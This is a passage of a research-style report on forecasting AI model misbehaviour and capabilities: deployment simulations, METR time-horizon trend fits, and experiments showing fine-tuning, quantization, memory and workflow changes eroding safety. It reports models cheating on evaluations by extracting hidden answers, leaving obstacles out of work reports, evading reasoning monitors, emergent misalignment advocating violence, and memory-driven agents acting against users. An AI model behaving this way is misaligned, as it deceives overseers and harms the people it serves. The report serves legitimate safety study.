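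If a judge can't tell simulated tool results from real ones, the simulation is plausible, but its failure rates could still be wrong. Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own sessions tests those rates more directly. According to OpenAI, the misalignment rates in the replays were just about within the error bars of the real rates. This is still an easy case, because the original session is the best guide to the tool results when the model follows the same path. If a new model takes a different path, the simulator has less to copy.

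The simulation predicted that GPT-5.5 would be slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories of internal coding work, for example by treating existing work as its own or acting when the user had only asked a question. OpenAI reports that nearly all of this misalignment was low severity. Level 3 cases made up 0.01% for both models, and level 4 never occurred. The card doesn't compare these predictions with what GPT-5.5 did in later use.

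Long sessions are a further problem for a method that replays only the last turn. After incidents with a long-running model in internal use, OpenAI paused the model's deployment and concluded that evaluations should match both the mix and the length of real sessions.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside evaluators have no access to ChatGPT's traffic. To find out how much this matters, Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. Forecasts from WildChat of which of two models would do better were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

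A companion analysis, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), added two older models, o3 and GPT-5. The rates from WildChat had a correlation of 0.65 with the real ones, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat at a rate similar to the real one, although the conversations took place long before that behaviour existed. This supports the idea that old conversations can bring out failures peculiar to a new model.

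Sheahan and Carroll report that forecast errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to agents and tools than for the others. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all eight misalignment categories, which include those six, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. The direction is plausible because WildChat contains mostly short chats. About 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

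External evaluators usually can't read a model's private reasoning. Without it, the average error for misalignment categories rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented multi-turn scenarios, and the two rankings of those models were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97. The agreement is surprising because Petri is designed to find serious failures such as deception and resistance to oversight. It may mean that ordinary conversations contain evidence of dangerous tendencies, or that Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary failures. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure which, and they acknowledge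 that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. Neither ranking predicts a failure rate that anyone could check against the other companies' real traffic.

### Later forecasts

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts when it releases new models. For GPT-5.5, in April 2026, it predicted that about 56 replies per 100,000 would break its harassment policy. OpenAI called the method experimental and said the estimates sometimes had significant biases. It also suspected that removing personal details from conversations was causing some replies to be wrongly counted as fabricating facts.

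OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that nobody could fairly check those forecasts. The company had changed the simulation software so much since April that the new measurements of GPT-5.5 were not comparable with the old predictions. A forecast of this kind therefore needs a stable measuring procedure as well as a stable system.

The new card forecasts 8.6 harassing replies per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models. This figure can't be compared with the 56 predicted for GPT-5.5 because the method changed. When OpenAI simulated both models with the new software, it expected about the same amount of disallowed content on average. It predicted a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and a fall of roughly 40% in bad responses on mental health. These were the only statistically significant changes, at a lenient 10% threshold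 with no correction for testing several categories at once. At that threshold, an average of one in ten unchanged categories would appear significant by chance.

Comparing one simulation with another removes errors that affect both models equally, but not errors that depend on the model, such as the one in the forecast for sexual content in GPT-5.2. The replay seems to have improved since then. When GPT-5.5 was replayed on its own conversations, the simulated rates were within a median factor of 1.2 of its real rates. But this check tests a model already in service on conversations from its own users, so it leaves out the context shift that comes with a new release. The median also doesn't show whether there were rare large errors like the one for calculator hacking.

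## Trend curves fitted across successive models

A developer planning months ahead can't use deployment simulation, which requires a finished model, but can fit a trend curve to the results of earlier models. In OpenAI's data, a line through past misbehaviour rates gave erratic forecasts. Developers and outside evaluators more often draw such lines for capabilities, and use them to judge when a future model might become dangerous.

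### How to build one

The best-known example comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity problems that a program can score automatically. One of the method's authors warned in a note for METR (2026) that the time horizon is not how long an AI can work independently, and that many readers overstate the precision of the measurements.

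METR builds the curve in four steps.

1. Skilled people complete the tasks against the clock. Where no reliable human time exists, METR uses an estimate.
2. The model attempts each task several times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. For a task that takes a person time t, the success probability is 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). The horizon is h, because the probability is one half when t = h. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
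4. METR plots the horizons of successive leading models against their release dates, on a logarithmic scale, and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time D.

If the latest model has horizon h₀, the forecast for d days later is h₀ × 2^(d/D), where D is the doubling time in days. The horizontal axis can also show training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, instead of time. This suits a developer who knows how large its next training run will be.

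### Three forecasts from the same data

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates from a larger set of 228 tasks. The highest was 320 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The table extends the trend from that model, using METR's doubling times for three fitting windows. The last column gives the date when the horizon would reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work.

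| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Growth per year | Forecast for November 2026 | Horizon reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold | 19 hours | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold | 37 hours | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17-fold | 93 hours | February 2027 |

The highest forecast is nearly five times the lowest after one year and 23 times the lowest after two. A long window averages out more noise but includes models that developers built in quite different ways, while a short one responds to recent changes but relies on few models. Collecting more past data can't determine which window is right, because that depends on whether the process that produced the growth has changed. Choosing a window therefore involves another form of the assumption that the failure mechanism is stable.

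Analysts disagree about why growth has sped up recently. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January figures, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. If so, the shortest window captures a temporary surge. But if AI models are increasingly helping to build their successors, even the shortest window could underestimate future growth.

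The forecast also depends on the choice of tasks. With METR's earlier set of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days and Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes. Those figures would give a forecast of 49 hours for November 2026 instead of 93. The new tasks made the trend line steeper because they lowered the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

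Even with fixed tasks, equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026) refitted the data with a more flexible curve in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI models, while outside that range difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. In METR's table, the time horizon grows from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. Most of that growth falls in the range where difficulty barely rises, so some of the rapid growth in the two shorter windows may be due to the scale and would not recur with longer tasks. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more broadly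 that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps, so whether progress looks exponential depends partly on the measure.

### Errors in the level and errors in the slope

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The software had penalised steep curves, which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the horizon came out too long. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's (2026) analysis of its modelling assumptions. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the data file behind METR's chart now gives about 4.9 hours for Opus 4.5 instead of 5.3.

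A 20% cut in the starting point is about a third of a doubling, so it delays every later milestone by about two months on the slowest trend and one month on the fastest. By comparison, the choice of window moved the 167-hour date by 17 months. The correction also made the line slightly less steep, because it affected recent models more than older ones.

The fitting can also mislead by lowering a model's estimated horizon when its results improve. When METR changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Failures on these easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, which raised the estimate at the long end, where the suite had few tasks and none over 30 hours.

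Most such problems affect the level of the curve more than its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor raises or lowers the whole curve without changing its slope. One possible bias that could change the slope remains untested. If METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, those tasks would look too short and growth would look too slow.

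A safety decision usually needs both the level and the slope, because the question is when a capability will cross a fixed line.

### Thresholds and the life of a test result

Developers' safety frameworks set capability thresholds beyond which a model needs stronger safeguards. If a model's horizon is a factor of m below a threshold and horizons double every D days, the trend reaches the threshold in D × log₂(m) days. A fourfold margin lasts two doublings, which is 393, 262 or 177 days on METR's three trends. A developer could use this figure to decide how long to rely on a test result.

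Early frameworks instead set fixed intervals between tests. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) and at least every three months. The 2024 version allowed up to six months' worth of improvements from further training and other techniques before retesting. On METR's trends, the horizon would grow by a factor of 1.9, 2.6 or 4.2 in six months, so whether that interval is cautious depends on the fitting window and the margin.

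Measurement error can exceed the margin. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from five to 66. If the true value were near the upper end, the model would already have exceeded a fourfold margin on the day of the test. A trend across new models also does not cover capability gains from tools that a provider adds to a model after its release.

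METR had to rely partly on a trend in June 2026, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI a right to review the report. The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) gives three estimates of its horizon:

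- 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule (95% interval 5 to 40 hours);
- 71 hours if METR discards the attempts that involved cheating (13 to 11,400 hours);
- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

METR considered none of these robust. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, and concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. This was a reasonable use of the available evidence, but relying on the trend assumes that the model follows it, which is what a test is supposed to check. A forecast from the trend would miss a model that had jumped well above it, and that model would be the most important one to catch.

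Anthropic set a threshold at the point where its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026, the company said it did not believe its models had reached that threshold. METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the resulting report, which found that scores on Anthropic's combined capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

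The interval is too wide for the data to show whether that crosses Anthropic's threshold, and the answer also depends on which models are in the fit and what caused the acceleration. Adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that number. If progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one. Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless took the report and Anthropic's policy to mean that the company had already crossed its threshold.

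### Scoring the forecasts on later models

A trend curve can be tested fairly by fitting it to the models available at one date and comparing its forecasts with later models. METR's January table allows a small test of this kind. Opus 4.6 appeared 73 days after Opus 4.5, and METR published its report on GPT-5.6 Sol 214 days after Opus 4.5. The forecasts below start from 320 minutes, and the "no change" row assumes the new model is only as capable as Opus 4.5.

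| Forecast | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 5.3 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Trend since 2019 | 6.9 hours | 11 hours |
| Trend since 2023 | 7.9 hours | 17 hours |
| Trend since 2024 | 9.4 hours | 28 hours |
| METR's estimate | 12 hours | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours |

The estimate for Opus 4.6 is above every forecast, but its interval of five to 66 hours includes them all. METR also found that the estimate drops to 7.2 hours when tasks with public text are excluded, which would put the model close to the slower trends. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which trend looks right depends on the rule for handling cheating. The estimate under the usual rule matches the slowest trend almost exactly, and the estimates under the other two rules are far above the fastest.

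Two new models aren't enough to show which window was best, because the slowest and fastest forecasts take about 20 months to get as far apart as the two ends of the interval for Opus 4.6. More precise measurements would make the comparison possible sooner, but METR now warns on its chart that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has published a similar trend for cybersecurity tasks. In November 2025 it estimated a doubling time of eight months, or 2.8-fold growth per year. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth per year. The revised trend fit past results better, but two later models exceeded both trends.

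A forecast of how well models reason without writing out their steps also proved too low. *Think Fast* used data up to April 2026 to predict how hard a problem models could solve this way, which matters for safety because overseers can't read reasoning that a model never writes down. Its median forecast had the time horizon for such problems possibly passing seven minutes by 2028 and reaching 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, by the same researchers, put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model solved nearly all of their tasks, but even the bottom of their wider range, eight minutes, is above the seven minutes forecast for 2028.

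Forecasts of practical performance have instead been too high. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares extrapolated benchmark trends with data on real research tasks inside two companies. At an 80% success rate, models could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after Naam's adjustment for ambiguous tasks and tool errors, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The extrapolated lengths were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. Correcting for a tenfold difference would still leave the extrapolations too long by a factor of three or four.

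The gap is a form of context shift, because METR's tasks are not a representative sample of research work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticises the tasks as unrealistic and the group of human testers as small and biased. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that capabilities had accelerated on three measures, but all three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models to do well. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially in November, but when models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, the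 staff judged that none were useful.

Growth on real tasks can look fast or slow depending on the success rate the analyst requires. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's S-shaped curve to these four figures, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths, gives a 50% horizon that rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. The fit is crude because most of these horizons lie below the range of the data, but it may explain why Naam sees slow progress where others see fast progress. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar on METR's own tasks.

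There is a good case for using trend curves despite these errors. A developer who makes no forecast still has to decide when to test and how much protection to build, and one who leaves those plans unchanged is in effect forecasting no change. In the table above, that forecast was too low by a factor of 2.2 for Opus 4.6, and even the slowest trend was closer.

The curves can also give useful warning. In January, the three trends implied that a model would reach 16 hours in April, June or October 2026. METR added its warning about values above 16 hours on 8 May, so anyone who took the faster trends seriously had reason to start writing harder tasks months earlier. Each forecast also gives a number and a date, so later results can show how wrong it was and in which direction, which isn't possible with a general statement that models may soon become dangerous. This is why the UK institute could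 correct its doubling time.

### Why a capability curve does not forecast behaviour

Harm depends on a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do, as well as its capabilities, so a capability curve alone cannot forecast it. Suppose a model attempts a certain harmful action in one session in 10,000 and succeeds in 20% of its attempts, causing harm 20 times in a million sessions. Suppose also that a capability curve correctly predicts a 60% success rate for the next model. That model would cause harm 60 times in a million sessions if it attempted the action equally often, six times if training had made attempts ten times rarer, and 600 times if training had made them ten times more common.

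Capability scores tend to rise smoothly because developers try to raise them with every release and because each score averages over many tasks. Propensities don't move steadily in one direction, as the misbehaviour rates of the GPT-5 releases showed, and developers try to correct bad ones when they notice them. This is probably why a forecast of "no change" was so hard to beat for those rates, although it does badly for capabilities.

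OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports a mix of results that no single line through a capability index would have predicted. The model was the first OpenAI released to the public that met the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. It performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, showed more signs of evaluation awareness, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

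Capability thresholds are still useful for harms that would be catastrophic even once, because a model can't carry out an attack beyond its abilities, whatever its propensities. METR focused on capability in the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation for this reason, and expects propensity to matter more as models improve. Capability and propensity are also hard to measure separately. GPT-5.6 Sol's tendency to cheat made its capability hard to estimate, and METR believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

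Even a steady decline in observed misbehaviour would be hard to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because OpenAI's monitoring caught it. METR says it could become more worried if later models showed much less misbehaviour, since those models might have learned to avoid detection.

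## Experiments that change a model after it has been tested

Trend curves compare one model with its successors, so they can't isolate the effect of a single update. Researchers can measure that effect by running the same tests before and after changing one part of a model. If the mix of contexts stays fixed, any difference beyond sampling error comes from the system change. Such experiments also give some idea of how large φ, the belief that an update makes nothing worse, could be.

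### Further training on harmless data

Developers often adapt a finished model to a new job by training it further on examples of that job, which is called fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, with no harmful examples, could make a model comply with harmful requests more often. One explanation, summarised in *SafeTune* (2026), is that a model's safety behaviour depends on a small part of its weights, which broad training overwrites. The experiments in *DataShield* (2026) suggest that fine-tuned models can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The models' internal activity separated the two as before, but it had shifted towards compliance.

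The filters around a model can degrade in the same way. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), researchers fine-tuned guard models, which screen for harmful content, on a general set of harmless instructions. The share of attacks that succeeded rose from 9.2% to 17.1% across four benchmarks. The increase was 13.0 percentage points on AdvBench but only 3.2 on HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. A developer who retested only on HarmBench might have attributed the change to chance.

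Results for medical fine-tuning are mixed. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety in multi-turn conversations, safety scores fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for a medically fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B and from 6.40 to 4.85 for one of Qwen3-32B. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) also compares Qwen3-8B with a medical version, which did worse on all six safety measures, including fairness between demographic groups.

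A larger comparison, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), found no overall effect of medical fine-tuning across 14 pairs of medical and general-purpose models, with an average of 270 responses per model. The medical models' violation rate was 3.4 percentage points lower on average, but only seven of the 14 pairs improved (p = 0.451). UltraMedical models were safer than their general counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. Google's MedGemma was less safe at four billion parameters and safer at 27 billion. The average is therefore a poor forecast for any one model, and "medical fine-tuning" is too broad a category for a single value of φ.

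### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that narrow training could cause failures on unrelated subjects, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. When they asked the model questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes recommended violence as a way to make quick money or argued for eradicating humanity, although the training data contained nothing of the kind.

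This result contradicts the assumption of a stable failure mechanism. The new failures arose in contexts far from the change, so a developer who tested only the model's coding would have found the expected insecure code but missed the other failures.

Two control conditions narrow down the cause. Betley and colleagues trained another copy of the model on secure code, and it did not become broadly misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the misalignment. They trained a further copy on insecure code that users had requested for a computer security class, and it did not become misaligned either. The important factor seems to be what the training data imply about the assistant's intentions.

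The failure rate depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions that the original researchers had picked because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions they had registered in advance. Neither figure measures how often the model fails in use, since few users ask such questions.

#### Replications

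Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, again with secure code as the control. Misalignment rose by 13.4 percentage points on their own benchmark of 240 unfinished sentences, which each model completed three times. They then trained 12 open models, with between four billion and 671 billion parameters, twice each using different random seeds. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly misaligned both times. Three more did so in only one run, so two training runs with the same data and starting model can lead to different conclusions about whether an update is safe.

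In most affected runs, the models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of seven affected runs, Schreiber and Goldstein could have stopped training when the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task but showed no significant misalignment. For GPT-4o, where they couldn't stop early, a lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the coding performance.

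They conclude that good training practice can prevent the problem, but their medical experiment makes this less certain. All 12 models became misaligned after training on reckless medical advice, and stopping the training early never prevented this without losing more than 10% of the task performance. Some of the misalignment may be what the models were directly taught, because the benchmark includes questions about harm and human safety.

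*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical. Its experiments also produced misalignment, but the effect was sensitive to minor properties of the training data. A few good examples at first seemed to correct the misaligned models almost instantly, but most of that recovery depended on differences in answer length. Once the researchers removed those differences, the models could again become misaligned and recover repeatedly.

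Other narrow training sets also produce high rates of misaligned answers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tests models fine-tuned in medicine, finance or sports, using eight answers to each of 168 prompts outside those fields. The answers were misaligned 26.8% of the time for medicine, 34.5% for finance and 27.3% for sports.

The broadest comparison so far is by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of failure, leaving out items on the same subject as the training. They measured each change as a share of the possible increase:

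shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

If deceptive answers rose from 50% to 65%, for example, the shift would be 0.3. The average shift across all datasets and behaviours ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on capability tests, so some of its apparent misalignment may be lost competence. Control models trained on the same prompts with good answers had shifts near zero.

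Qwen3.8-27B's misalignment rate barely changed, from 13.5% to 13.7%. Domingues and colleagues suspect that their fine-tuning method had less effect on this model's unusual architecture because it adjusted the attention components in only 16 of 64 layers. If so, the model may be no more robust than the others. They also found no clear relationship between a model's size and the effect of fine-tuning. This doesn't rule out the threshold that Schreiber and Goldstein suggest, because none of the eight models was larger than 70 billion parameters. However, the results show that other training data can cause large effects in much smaller models.

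A developer's existing tests might not have revealed these changes. The eight questions from the original study, which many later studies reuse, rank models reasonably well by overall misalignment but can completely miss a change in one behaviour. The eight models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of zero on these questions, but their discriminatory answers shifted by 0.18 on the larger benchmark. Models trained on a mathematics dataset also scored zero on the eight questions, but the benchmark showed a shift of 0.31 in deception.

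#### Why narrow training has broad effects

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the best-known explanation of emergent misalignment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on incorrect answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of incorrect answers caused broad misalignment, as measured on 44 test prompts, and the corresponding correct answers did not.

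Wang and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to compare the model before and after fine-tuning. One feature that became more active normally responds to the speech of morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o caused misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced them. They infer that GPT-4o had learned to imitate such characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice makes one of these characters more prominent, so the model also takes on the character's other habits.

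This explanation suggests that developers could monitor the feature as well as test answers. The feature was already more active when 5% of the training examples were bad, although the misalignment score was still 0%. The score rose above zero only when bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code. Wang and colleagues also trained a model to cheat on programming tasks. It too scored 0%, but it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, and the feature was more active in that model.

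Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on test prompts before narrow fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores on the same prompts afterwards. If this also works for ordinary updates, it would help developers decide which contexts to test again.

The damage often appears easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on correct code for 35 steps, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarises work by Dubiński and colleagues, who found that three common remedies left some misalignment that particular contexts, including harmless ones, could still trigger. The remedies lowered the rate even in those contexts. A repaired model can therefore pass the test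 that exposed the problem and still fail more often than the original model in other contexts.

### Compressing the weights

Quantization shrinks a model by storing each weight in fewer bits, and providers and hobbyists often check afterward only whether the smaller version is still useful. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 45 compressed versions of six small models with less compressed baselines. In nine of them, text quality improved or stayed within two percentage points of the baseline, while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by at least ten points. In the worst case, a version of Llama-3.2-1B scored 8.5 points higher on quality and refused 68 points less often. All the refusal losses the paper lists for such versions are whole multiples of 1/220, so the test probably had 220 prompts, and the Llama version answered 150 more of them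 than its baseline did.

The risk varied greatly with the format.

| Format | Versions tested | Versions rejected on safety | Largest change in refusal (model judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 8 bits | 16 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| 4 bits, Q4_K_M | 6 | 1 | 2.7 points |
| 2 or 3 bits | 12 | 4 | 16.4 points |
| 4 bits, AWQ or GPTQ | 11 | 9 | 56.8 points |

A track record like this could support a value for φ. By the earlier formula, (n + 1)/(n + 2), 16 acceptable versions out of 16 would justify a probability of about 94% that the next 5- to 8-bit version will also be acceptable. The true figure is less certain, because the 16 versions come from only six models and "acceptable" is a weaker standard than "no worse". Pooling all 45 versions in this calculation would hide the difference between the formats.

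The effect of compression on safety can vary in direction even within a single format. Kaya (2026) reports a preregistered study of three small models in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* On 400 prompts designed to get round refusals, Llama-3.2-3B complied 45.0% of the time before 4-bit compression and 34.8% after it, but the compressed model also refused more harmless requests written in a similar style. Qwen2.5-3B did not change significantly on these prompts, but its rate of harmful replies rose from 18.0% to 24.2% in a 562-request stress test of how easily refusal gives way. Qwen3-4B did not change significantly in either test.

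Kaya also measured how much the results vary when a change has no real effect. Compressing the models to 8 bits left their overall rates in the stress test about the same, but the grader's verdict changed for 3% to 10% of the prompts. For Qwen2.5-3B, about 54 of 562 verdicts changed, and nearly all of these changes offset one another. A developer who compares two versions prompt by prompt will therefore find many apparent regressions even after a harmless update. This makes it harder to interpret the finding in *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) that 6% to 21% of previously unbiased test items became biased at 3 bits, because that figure leaves out items that changed from biased to unbiased.

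Kaya tested whether any disturbance of this size would have the same effect by adding random errors as large as the rounding errors from compression. The random errors changed almost nothing on average, whereas the real rounding errors changed behaviour roughly in proportion to their size. Half the rounding error was enough to lower Llama's compliance by 5.8 points, though its predictions of ordinary text barely changed. This supports Littlewood and Strigini's warning that knowing a software change is small offers little reassurance.

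Inspecting a changed model's internals doesn't reliably replace testing it again. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that quantized models keep the original internal direction associated with refusal, while pruned models, which have had some weights removed, don't keep it and are less safe. But Kadadekar found the refusal direction almost intact in every quantized version examined, including those that had stopped refusing.

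### New instructions, tools and extra computation

A provider can also change the software around a model without changing the model's weights. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested several such changes. The table gives the share of cases in which the agent failed, either by fulfilling a request for harmful code or by accepting a software project that contained malicious code.

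| Change | Model | Failures before | Failures after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of strategies from past coding tasks | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Note that memories are only for reference | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Automatically optimised workflow | Qwen2.5-72B | 54.4% | 83.1% |
| Safety instruction added to that workflow | Qwen2.5-72B | 83.1% | 77.5% |
| Instruction to check outside projects for danger | Qwen3-235B | 92.7% | 31.0% |
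| Instruction to check outside projects for danger | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 31.5% |

The figures in the first four rows match whole numbers of cases out of 160, and those in the last two are based on 371 projects. The largest improvement in the table came from a sentence or two of instructions. But all the projects were malicious, so the result doesn't show how many safe projects the more cautious agents would reject.

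The optimised workflow used more computation per answer, producing three drafts and choosing among them. Shao and colleagues found that the selection step favoured more detailed solutions, which were sometimes the more harmful ones, although nothing about the workflow looked dangerous. A rough calculation supports this finding. If each draft independently had a 54.4% chance of fulfilling the harmful request, at least one of the three would do so 90.5% of the time, and a majority would do so 56.6% of the time. The observed rate was 83.1%, much closer to 90.5%.

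Extra computation can also make a model more capable, which would make a pre-release capability test out of date, but almost all of the increase in harm here came from fewer refusals. Before the change, the agent refused 36.3% of the requests and fulfilled 85% of the rest. Afterwards, it refused 5.6% and fulfilled 88% of the rest.

Tools can cause failures that depend on where the agent later uses them. In 25 pairs of tasks, Shao and colleagues first gave an agent a harmless job for which it might write a tool and then a similar job with a hidden security risk. Across eight models, the second job went wrong 65.5% of the time on average. In another example, an agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records, where age and postcode could still identify patients. Tests of the tool on customer records would not have revealed the problem.

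### Memory and agents that change themselves

The memory experiment in the table's first row had one of the largest effects here, even though the weights stayed the same. The agent spent three rounds solving ordinary programming problems and kept a summary of the strategies that worked. Its refusal rate for harmful coding requests then dropped from 99.4% to 54.4%. It fulfilled 33 harmful requests instead of one, so repeating the original test would have made the change obvious. Testing the agent only with an empty memory would not have detected it.

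An agent can also learn from its memory to seek approval at the user's or the company's expense. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in which past actions, such as granting refunds, had earned good ratings. With these memories, seven leading models acted against someone's interests in 71.8% of cases on average, for example by offering refunds that nobody had asked for. A reminder not to treat past experience as a rule reduced the rate to 51.4%. Without the memories, it was zero. The researchers invented these histories, so the results show that misleading memories can cause this behavior, but not how often real use would create such memories.

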